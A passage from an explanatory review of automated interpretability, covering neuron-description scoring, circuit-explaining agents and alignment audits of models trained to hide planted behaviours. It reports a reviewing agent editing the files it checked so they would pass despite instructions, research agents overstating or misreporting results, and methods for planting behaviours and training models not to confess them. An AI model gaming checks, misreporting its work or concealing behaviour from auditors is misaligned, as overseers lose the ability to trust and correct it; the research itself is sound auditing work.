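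Choosing among candidate descriptions made a large difference for some neurons. For one, the candidates included "specific terms related to technical information", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86.

Choi and colleagues used the trained explainer to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in the model. They described positive and negative activations separately, choosing the best of 25 attempts each time. At about 4.6 cents a neuron, the whole set would cost roughly $21,000. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that outscored the trained GPT-4o mini, so a model evidently does not need to be very large to write descriptions that score well.

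On a subset of neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and human ones 0.55. This doesn't show that the explainer understands neurons better than people do, because Choi and colleagues had selected its descriptions by simulation score, while the people had presumably tried to write something informative. The simulator had also been fine-tuned on machine-written descriptions, so it may work better with their phrasing. Each score was based on 20 excerpts with very strong activations and five random ones. The calculation about "2000" and "2001" also used five random excerpts, so this test would miss a rare false alarm just as easily.

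Choi and colleagues say that some behaviours depend on activations below the top range, which their descriptions may not cover. They planned to extend the descriptions.

### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the kind of control that the dead salmon study proposed for interpretability in general. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies that had learned little or nothing. Some copies had the models' initial weights from before training. Others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings.

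They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write the descriptions, and scored these by fuzzing. The score was the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above a wrongly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were often similar too.

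Another version of the model scored close to chance. It had the trained weights, but every token received a new random vector each time it appeared. The fuzzing score can therefore reveal when an SAE has nothing regular to find, but not whether any regularity it does find comes from training or was already in the text.

As in the random copies of BERT, different words still have different vectors, so an SAE can find a feature that activates on one particular word, and the description "responds to this word" will be correct. Heap and colleagues measured how far features were tied to single words by calculating an entropy,

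H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.) A feature that activates on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

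The trained and random networks did differ, then, but the usual scores missed the difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not guarantee that an SAE has found features the network learned and uses in its computation. They recommend routinely comparing results with random networks and developing measures of how abstract a feature is. They do not claim that SAE features of trained models are meaningless, and say some clearly come from learned computation.

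Earlier comparisons were more favourable. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that scores of this kind separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smaller models, but it narrowed as the models grew. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that text may be a special case, because a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. They also mention that the scores may be defensible, because a random network does perform a simple computation and the SAE may be describing it faithfully.

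That defence seems right, since the descriptions of a random network can be true. But because those descriptions also score highly, a high average score is not evidence that a method has uncovered what a model learned.

### Where a feature activates and what it does

A high simulation score shows that a description predicts a feature's activations on texts like those in the test. Many descriptions fail this test, and a high score helps researchers find candidates to study. But it doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the feature. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or add one to a count of sentences. The description "responds to full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

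Bills and colleagues did have a score that involved the model's output. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2 XL's predictions changed. As Atkinson and Feucht present it, the score is

1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

where D is the average change in the predicted distribution of next tokens. In the second term, the neuron has its average activation everywhere. If the simulated activations do a quarter as much damage as the average ones, the score is 0.75. This was expensive, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

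Even this score would not show what the full-stop neuron is for. The description affects the score only through the activations the simulator predicts from it, and those are the same whether the neuron is involved in capital letters or in counting. A researcher would have to change the neuron's activation and see whether this affects capital letters or counting.

A feature can have a clear role even when its description scores poorly. EleutherAI describe a feature in a small Pythia model that activates on function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern. Its effect on the output is easy to describe, because it raises the scores of "she", "her" and similar words. But the description "this feature promotes feminine pronouns" would do badly on simulation, detection and fuzzing because it doesn't specify where the feature activates, even though it is more informative than a description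 of the activations.

Transluce has since released models that seem to address this gap. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists several from December 2025 and January 2026. Some have names that mention features, and others have names that mention activation patching and input ablation. For one of the feature models, Transluce cites *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a 2025 paper by Li, Guo and colleagues. An explainer could predict the results of experiments such as patching, rather than activations, and researchers could again check its answers without a human-written answer key. They would still have to decide which interventions to test it on.

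## Agents that explain circuits

Working out a neuron's part in a computation takes more than knowing when it activates. Doing this by hand is slow, so several groups have tried interpretability agents, which are language models that design and run experiments on another model and write up an explanation. Agents that explain circuits start from components that someone has already identified and have to explain what each one does, whereas auditing agents search a model for hidden behaviour.

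Replication-based evaluation scores an agent by comparing its explanations of circuits with those published by human researchers. Haklay and colleagues built an agent, scored it this way on six published circuits, and then examined how informative the score was.

### Six published circuits as an answer key

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 language model from Anthropic. It studies one component at a time, using four tools and 20 prompts for the task. One tool patches activations, and another shows where an attention head attends. A third, the logit lens, converts a component's output directly into next-token scores, as if it were the output of the last layer. The fourth lists the tokens in a prompt with their positions.

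In each round, Claude interprets the latest results, writes a few hypotheses and chooses further experiments, often with prompts it writes itself. It took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Finally, it groups components with similar descriptions, without running more experiments.

In one sample run, the agent studied head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) of GPT-2 small, a name mover in the IOI circuit. It tried verbs other than "gave", changed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name. According to the published analysis, the head copies whichever name it attends to, while the S-inhibition heads steer its attention away from the repeated name. The agent looked at each head on its own, and it seems to have credited this head with a choice that depends on other heads.

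The six circuits come from five tasks. In the acronym task, the model completes "The Chief Executive Officer" with the last letter of "CEO". In the coloured objects task, it names the colour of one of several objects in the prompt, and in the entity tracking task, it names the object in a particular box.

| Task | Model | Components | Groups | Share in largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
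| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

A second language model, GPT-5, acts as the judge. It reads a description by the agent and picks the closest match among the human descriptions for that circuit. Haklay and colleagues report three metrics:

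- **Component functionality accuracy** is the share of components whose descriptions the judge matches to the right human group.
- **Cluster functionality accuracy** uses the agent's descriptions of its groups. The judge matches each group to a human one, and the group's score is the share of its components that belong there. The metric is the average over the agent's groups.
- **Component assignment accuracy** ignores the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the human groups, one to one, in whichever way gives the most agreement, and counts the share of components that end up in matching groups.

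Suppose the human groups are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}, and the agent's are {1, 2, 4}, {3, 5} and {6}. If the judge matches them in that order, cluster functionality accuracy is the average of 2/3, 1/2 and 1, or 0.72. Component assignment accuracy is 4/6, or 0.67. The first is higher because it weights each group equally, whatever its size.

The agent's explanations often agreed with the human ones, though seldom perfectly. But some of this agreement is easy to get. The last column of the table on component functionality shows how an agent would score if it gave every component the most common role. In the greater-than circuit, the eight heads form one group and the four MLP layers form the other, so an agent only has to tell heads from MLP layers to group them correctly. The judge also answers a multiple-choice question, which can hide errors, as it did when FIND graded descriptions of functions.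 A judge with six roles to choose from would probably still match the description of head 9.9 to the name movers.

Haklay and colleagues also tried a one-pass baseline. They gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments, including patches from randomly chosen prompts, and asked for a description straight away. The baseline did about as well as the agent. They still see an advantage in the agent because it can test a hypothesis on new prompts and revise it, and they rightly point out that the metrics don't measure this. But the result is equally compatible with the extra experiments having added little, and a metric based only on final answers can't distinguish these possibilities.

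### Where the human answers are doubtful

Some disagreements between the agent and the published analyses may come from errors in the analyses. Tigges and colleagues (2024) had called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of them.

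This is weaker evidence against the label than it sounds, because Tigges and colleagues described what the head does on IOI prompts, and it might behave differently elsewhere. The head also favours the previous token in 42 per cent of texts, far more often than chance would predict, so the label has some basis, though it is probably too simple.

The evidence from entity tracking is stronger because it concerns the task itself. The published analysis lists 40 value fetcher heads, which should attend to the correct object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most to the correct object in at least half of the examples, and one did so in 2 per cent. For another head, the logit lens most often favoured a wrong object from the prompt.

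A third test supported the published label more. Replacing a head's activation with one from another prompt should seldom make the correct answer more likely, unless the head was suppressing that answer. For every head, the replacement made the correct answer more likely in at most 18 per cent of examples. The heads may therefore mostly help with the task, but not all by fetching the object. An agent that described these differences accurately could lose marks for it, since 40 of the circuit's 64 components are labelled value fetchers.

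### Remembering and guessing

The IOI paper has been public since 2022, and Claude has memorized much of the circuit it describes. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude, without tools or internet access, to list the heads in the circuit and their roles. The printed response places 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups and wrongly adds two to the duplicate token heads. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit, with more mistakes. The agent's sample description of head 9.9 includes the head's number, so a judge shown that number could match the description from memory.

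This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the experiments and most of its explanations did not use the paper's terms (although the one-pass baseline once called head 9.9 a "name mover"). Its answers were also imperfect, even though it could recite most of the correct ones.

Claude said that it did not know of a published circuit for entity tracking. Without running any experiments, it then guessed that some heads would link objects to boxes, others would carry this information forward, and later ones would find the right box and copy its contents. This guess broadly agrees with the paper's conclusions. The same few kinds of head keep appearing in this literature, so an informed guess has a good chance of being right.

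To separate memory from reasoning, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results that the tools returned on the IOI task. They shuffled the values in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

(1 − α) · original + α · shuffled

At α = 0, Claude sees the real results, and at α = 1 it sees only shuffled values. The accuracy of both the agent and the one-pass baseline barely changed at moderate noise but fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. If Claude had relied only on memory, noise should have made little difference at any level.

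The good performance at moderate noise is harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary" and the shuffled version gives 0.8 to some other word. At α = 0.7, the real pattern contributes 0.24 to "Mary" and the noise contributes 0.56 to the other word. The other word gets more attention on any single prompt, but it is a different word each time, so "Mary" could still stand out over ten prompts. Claude may have detected the real pattern despite the noise or relied on memory, and Haklay and colleagues leave both explanations open.

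Even the fall at high noise does not show that Claude worked out the roles for itself. It may have used the evidence to recognise which role from the paper a head resembled, and shuffling the evidence would disrupt that too. Renumbering the heads within each layer would be a useful extra control because it would make remembered head numbers useless without changing the model's computation, although Claude could still recognise a familiar role.

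### Scoring the groups by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no human explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change what the model does. They make two separate swaps for each pair of heads. One exchanges the key and query weights, which determine where a head attends, and the other exchanges the value and output weights, which determine what it writes. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

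dist(h₁, h₂) = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the model's next-token probabilities differ before and after a swap. They computed these distances on 40 examples per task.

A silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits the distances. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

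(b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the score is 0.67. With the values reversed, the score is −0.67, which suggests the head is in the wrong group. The score for a grouping is the average over its heads.

The table compares the scores of random groups, the published groups and the two systems' groups. Kendall's τ measures how closely the ranking of groupings by score matches their ranking by agreement with the published groups. It is 1 if the two rankings are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

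| Task | Random | Published | Agent: mean (best) | One-pass: mean (best) | Kendall's τ (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.739 (0.00) |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.034 (0.81) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.506 (0.02) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.318 (0.02) |
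| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.378 (0.00) |

Greater-than is missing, presumably because the measure covers only attention heads and all the heads in that circuit belong to one group.

The published groups beat random ones on every task, and the correlation is positive on four of the five. Haklay and colleagues take these results as a sign that the measure captures something real. But they introduced the measure because published groups may be unreliable, and both results rely on those groups. The correlation is missing on Pythia-160M, the model with the doubtful previous-token head. This could mean that the published groups for Pythia are wrong or that the measure is bad. On three tasks, the agent's best groupings outscored the published ones, which is ambiguous in the same way.

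The comparison with random groups still provides some evidence, since groups with no basis in the model would be unlikely to beat chance five times. A more independent test would apply the measure to artificial transformers whose heads have known roles.

Even a perfect version of the measure would assess only the grouping, so an agent could sort every head correctly, describe every group wrongly and still get the top score. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also seem interchangeable, even if they do different things. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose the best of several runs.

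*S^3martCirc* avoids human-written roles by sorting components into only two kinds, those that pass information along and those that transform it. It sorts them by how much they change the similarities between tokens. This is easy to compute but too coarse for most purposes, and the line between the two kinds is not obvious. For example, the method's illustration classes name movers as transforming information, although the IOI paper describes them as copying names.

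### Roles known from source code

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, took their answers from source code rather than earlier analyses. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, uses 84 of the InterpBench transformers, which Gupta and colleagues trained to follow known programs. The benchmark excludes IOI because an agent might remember it.

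The circuits have 163 components in total, with one to ten in each circuit. For every component, Khan and colleagues looked up which program variable it carries, then wrote a short description and assigned one of five tags.

| Tag | Kind of component | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP layer | 72 | Transforms the value at each position |
| Combiner | MLP layer | 33 | Merges two or more signals |
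| Indicator | MLP layer | 15 | Detects a property of a token |
| Aggregator | Attention head | 32 | Summarises several positions, for example by counting |
| Router | Attention head | 11 | Moves content from one position to another |

The agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It observes a component's activations, proposes a hypothesis, then writes and runs code for a causal test. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to three in all. It sees the five tags only after it has studied every component. At the end, it describes the task the whole circuit performs.

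On the program that computes the running fraction of "x" tokens, HyVE found that the first MLP layer gave very different outputs for "x" and for other tokens. It guessed that the layer detects "x", and confirmed this by patching outputs between the two kinds of token. It then correctly described the attention head as computing the running fraction, but wrongly said that the head does this by attending mostly to the "x" positions. The head attends equally to all positions so far. The program makes this error clear, whereas a human description of a natural circuit might contain the same mistake.

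The table gives the results with four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded all the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues used the lower of the two grades. They found no consistent sign that either grader favoured its own answers. A partly correct description of a component counts as half a correct one.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
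|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tag | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description of the component | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Description of the task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. An agent that called every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper would get 104 of the 163 tags right, or 64 per cent, without running any experiments. Qwen scored only slightly higher. The descriptions are a better test, and the best score on them was 0.59.

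Khan and colleagues found that most problems arose after the agents had formed a hypothesis. On a subset of 17 components, the hypotheses of GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini nearly always followed from what the agent had observed, with an average rating of 1.94 out of 2. Their plans for testing the hypotheses scored lower, at 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. The plan ratings are rough because the two human raters often disagreed. In one case, HyVE's hypothesis was that a layer combined information from earlier words to detect spam, but its plan was only to disable parts of the layer and see whether performance fell. This test could show that the layer matters, but not that it combines information from earlier words.

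GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Common errors included arrays of the wrong shape and miscounted positions. When HyVE runs out of attempts, it keeps its last hypothesis as a tentative explanation, so some of the scored explanations never passed a test.

Skipping the causal tests altogether lowered the task score from 0.83 to 0.69 for Gemini and from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude, but only from 0.63 to 0.60 for GPT-5.4. Testing helps, at least when the code runs, but the agents get most of their score without it.

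A comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, illustrates the same point more clearly. Khan and colleagues gave it the same information as HyVE on 31 tasks, and the same underlying Claude model, but let it choose its own way of working. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, in 77 per cent of cases, but ran a causal test in only 15 of the 31. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model under study.

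An agent can therefore still make an informed guess even when the correct answers are reliably known. Anyone who sees "x a c x" turned into 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 has a fair chance of guessing that the program computes the running fraction of x's. HyVE did score higher on tags and component descriptions, which are harder to guess from examples. Memorization is less of a concern here than with IOI, though InterpBench is public and the Tracr paper used the running fraction as its main example.

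### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B. Mamidanna and colleagues (2025) had found a circuit that this model uses to complete sums such as "A + B + C =". Their paper appeared after the reported training cut-offs of the three language models used for HyVE in this test, so those models had probably not been trained on it. The paper did not give a role for each component, and there was no source code to consult, so Khan and colleagues worked out reference roles for ten components by hand, using 99 sums that Llama answered correctly.

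For some components the evidence was clear. Head 16.21 directs nearly all its attention to A at the last token, and removing its output there lowered accuracy from 100 to 19 per cent. Others were backups. Removing head 15.31, which carries information about C, made almost no difference until the researchers also suppressed the main head for C, and then accuracy fell from 75 to 41 per cent. Four of the ten components were chosen to mislead. Under the logit lens they appeared to help produce the answer, but removing any one of them hardly affected accuracy.

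Three people compared HyVE's descriptions with the reference roles. With Claude, eight were correct and two partly correct. With GPT-5.4, six were correct, three partly correct and one wrong. Gemini had done best on the benchmark's descriptions, but here only one was correct, two were partly correct and seven were wrong. It often treated a suggestive signal as causal. The benchmark may not have revealed this weakness because its circuits contain only components that training had tied to a variable of the program.

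HyVE's best result was on head 16.1, a backup for two other heads. With Claude, it first guessed that the head was a main route for C, but found that removing the head had no effect. It then revised its hypothesis and confirmed that the head matters when the other two are removed. An agent that stopped after the first test might have called the head irrelevant.

One circuit with ten components is too little evidence to rank language models with any confidence. The reference roles, like any human analysis, could also be wrong. Khan and colleagues derived them with much the same tools that HyVE uses, so the people and the method could share a mistake, as with ACDC. Ziyu Yao, one of Khan's colleagues on this work, had also co-written the paper on the circuit.

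### Rerunning the research

A correct answer can come from memory or a lucky guess, so it makes sense to check the work behind it too. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an agent that reviews interpretability research by running its code. The agent checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether a second run gives the same results, and whether the findings hold for new data or another model.

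They tried it on 30 pieces of research. Ten were an agent's attempts to replicate published findings, ten were an agent's work on open questions, and ten were human researchers' code repositories. Over 90 per cent had at least one problem with reproducibility, often because some of the code did not run.

In the IOI replication, the research agent reported that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. But the circuit it tested retained −4.2 per cent of the model's logit difference, which means that the circuit slightly preferred the wrong name on average. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. A grader that compared the agent's conclusion with the IOI paper would have rewarded the agent for ignoring its own experiment.

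Another agent claimed to have found the circuit that recognises unanswerable questions, but disabling that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. A third agent calculated a score on only the first 20 examples and did not disclose this. The score improved from 0.66 to 0.72 when calculated on the full data.

MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on over 80 per cent of the checks. Versions that could not run the code, or could read only the final report, agreed on about 45 per cent. The full version found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found, or 77 per cent, and reported another 51 that they had not. If all 51 were real, it found more problems than the experts did, but if none were, 43 per cent of the problems it reported were false alarms. Most of the 51 were probably real, because the experts gave its reviews average ratings above 4.7 out of 5. However,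 the experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them reviewed each piece of research. Some of the extra problems were matters of taste, such as repeated code.

The reviewing agent needs watching too. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that they would pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked changes. The experts also caught 20 problems that the reviewing agent missed. In one case, a research agent had presented a figure from a single translation task as an average over all the tasks.

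Rerunning the code can show that an explanation lacks support, which is useful when agents produce research faster than people can check it. The experts needed 2.2 hours per review, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes to review an agent's work. But an explanation can be wrong even if its code runs perfectly, particularly if nobody thought of the experiment that would refute it.

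In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) also gave credit for method when they evaluated their own research agent. The agent received the main claim of each of 16 recent papers, without the paper or its code, and had to design experiments to test it. Three human experts graded its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis, and gave it between 83 and 92 per cent on each, about 9 to 13 points more than Claude Code. This grading rewards the kind of work that Haklay and colleagues could not credit. But the papers had reported every claim as a finding, so an agent that tended to confirm whatever it was told would seldom have lost marks for it. Including some false claims would show how often the agent rejects them.

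## Models trained to hide a known behaviour or rule

Developers can train an ordinary language model to behave in some unusual way and not to admit it, then ask investigators to find the behaviour. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Model organisms can be far larger than the artificial transformers in InterpBench, but developers know only what behaviour they trained into the model, not how its weights produce it.

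### A hidden objective and four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) proposed testing audits with a game. One team trains a model with a known problem, and other teams try to find out what the problem is.

The hidden objective in their game was to exploit the errors of reward models. A reward model is a network that predicts how people would rate a response, and developers use its predictions to train a language model. Where the predictions are wrong, the language model can receive a high reward for something people don't want. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) borrowed two techniques from this game: training on documents that describe a behaviour, and further training against revealing it.

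The AuditBench materials include a sample outline for such documents. In it, a fictional Oxford study finds that reward models across the industry favour certain behaviours that users dislike, such as including chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. In the outline, reward models also give very low scores to responses that admit to such flaws. Documents like these describe a behaviour to the model without giving it demonstrations to copy.

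Three of the four teams found the objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), their techniques included looking at which SAE features were active. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no access to the model's internals. They had the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. A model trained to be discreet as an assistant may be less discreet when it writes as the user.

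Three successes out of four is encouraging but imprecise. If the teams were a random sample of possible teams, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19 to 99 per cent. All four also studied the same model, so we can infer little from the game about how they would have done on another one. In a different game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) hid models that deliberately underperform, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify them.

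### Agents that can play the game again

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes language model agents that can start afresh each time. An investigator agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and tended to stick to its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

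For comparison, four independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would include at least one success about 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Much of the improvement could therefore come from having more attempts, although someone or something still has to pick out the right answer.

Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning the game. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this in conversation with the model. However, Anthropic had developed the agent on this game, so its success rate may not carry over to other games.

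Two other agents had easier or broader jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had specified, and in 88 per cent of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

### How AuditBench plants and hides a behaviour

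Testing tools on a single hidden objective cannot show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as giving Anthropic researchers nothing but positive feedback or slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

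They planted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Transcript distillation** trains the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 general ones.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning** trains it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Some of the resulting models readily confessed their hidden behaviour in words. In a summary of the project, Sheshadri and colleagues report confession rates of about 9 per cent for the transcript models and 51 per cent for the document models. To reduce these rates, they collected conversations in which a model confessed and rewrote its responses to remove the confession. They trained one version of each model to imitate the rewritten responses, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and another with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), using the rewritten responses as good examples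 and the confessions as bad ones. KTO was more effective, and reduced the confession rates in the first release to about 1 and 2 per cent.

Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 models. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times for each model and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

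### Which tools helped

Three of the black-box tools change how the agent samples text from the target. Prefilling forces a response to begin with words the agent chooses. User sampling has the target write the user's message, and text completion has it continue text outside any conversation. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent receives all the results. Petri, another black-box tool, is an automated auditor that holds its own conversations with the target. The agent can read summaries and transcripts of them.

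| Tool, in addition to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The best tool, scaffolded text completion, succeeded mostly on the document models. It found the behaviour in 86.6 per cent of runs on document models with SFT and 82.6 per cent on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0 per cent, so it must have succeeded in only about 31 per cent of runs on the transcript models. This pattern makes sense because the document models learned their behaviour from plain text, and the tool has them write plain text. The tool may in effect recover pieces of the training data. It would be less useful for a behaviour that had developed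 without any documents describing it.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools. Two steer the model by adding a direction to its activations, one towards honest responses and the other towards the kind of response a prefilled confession produces. The other three are SAE features, the logit lens, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations.

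On document models trained with SFT, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On transcript models trained with SFT, they changed the rate by less than one point. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 points for document models and 3.8 for transcript models. Averaged over all four kinds of model, the gains and losses nearly cancel. A researcher could therefore have concluded that access to a model's internals helps or hurts, depending on whether they tested only the document models with SFT or only the KTO models.

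SAE features did help in some cases. One such case involved scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific laws. On the document model with SFT, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAE features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But it found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

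None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document model with SFT and 14 of 16 on the transcript model. When asked to write a user's message, the model often wrote one from someone claiming to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested messages from users at different companies and noticed that the model treated them differently.

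A poor result may also reflect a particular tool's design. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a different honesty-steering tool found the behaviour in about 83 to 91 per cent of runs on AuditBench's document models, compared with about 35 to 39 per cent for the original tool and 42 to 44 per cent for an investigator without steering. This white-box tool matched the best black-box ones, though only on the kind of model that was easiest to audit. The original tool's low score was therefore not evidence against steering in general.

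### When an agent has the evidence and misses the answer

Before giving the tools to the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether the tools' outputs contained useful evidence. Some tools did well on this check but did not help the agent, a pattern the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that the agent often didn't use a good tool. It never called text completion in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. When it used prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded tools avoid this problem by generating varied prompts automatically.

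Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct that was not part of their hidden behaviour, and the agent investigated these false confessions. When it read Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri did help with one behaviour that tends to emerge over several turns, giving in to users who are wrong. The agent found it in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without. But it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without.

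The agent could fail to draw the right conclusion even when it had relevant evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the expected test results. The model's SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. In response, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for the cheating.

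Checking a tool's outputs is easier than the audit, partly because in one version the judge knows the hidden behaviour and only has to say whether an output points to it. A judge who knows about the cheating will immediately see that the programming feature is relevant, while an investigator has to think of the cheating first. Studies that show researchers a feature together with the behaviour it supposedly reveals have the same weakness.

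The gap also depends on the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest it may narrow as agents become more capable, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was already far behind the leading models by late 2026. AuditBench's success rates are best read as results for a particular agent using a particular tool.

### Ten guesses and fourteen answers

A run succeeds if any one of its ten guesses matches the hidden behaviour, even if the other nine are wrong. This is reasonable if a person will follow up every guess, but an overseer who acted on all ten could act on up to nine false accusations in a successful run. Broad guesses such as "flatters the user" also have some chance of matching by luck. Researchers could estimate that chance by running the agent on the original Llama model and counting how often its guesses match one of the 14 behaviours.

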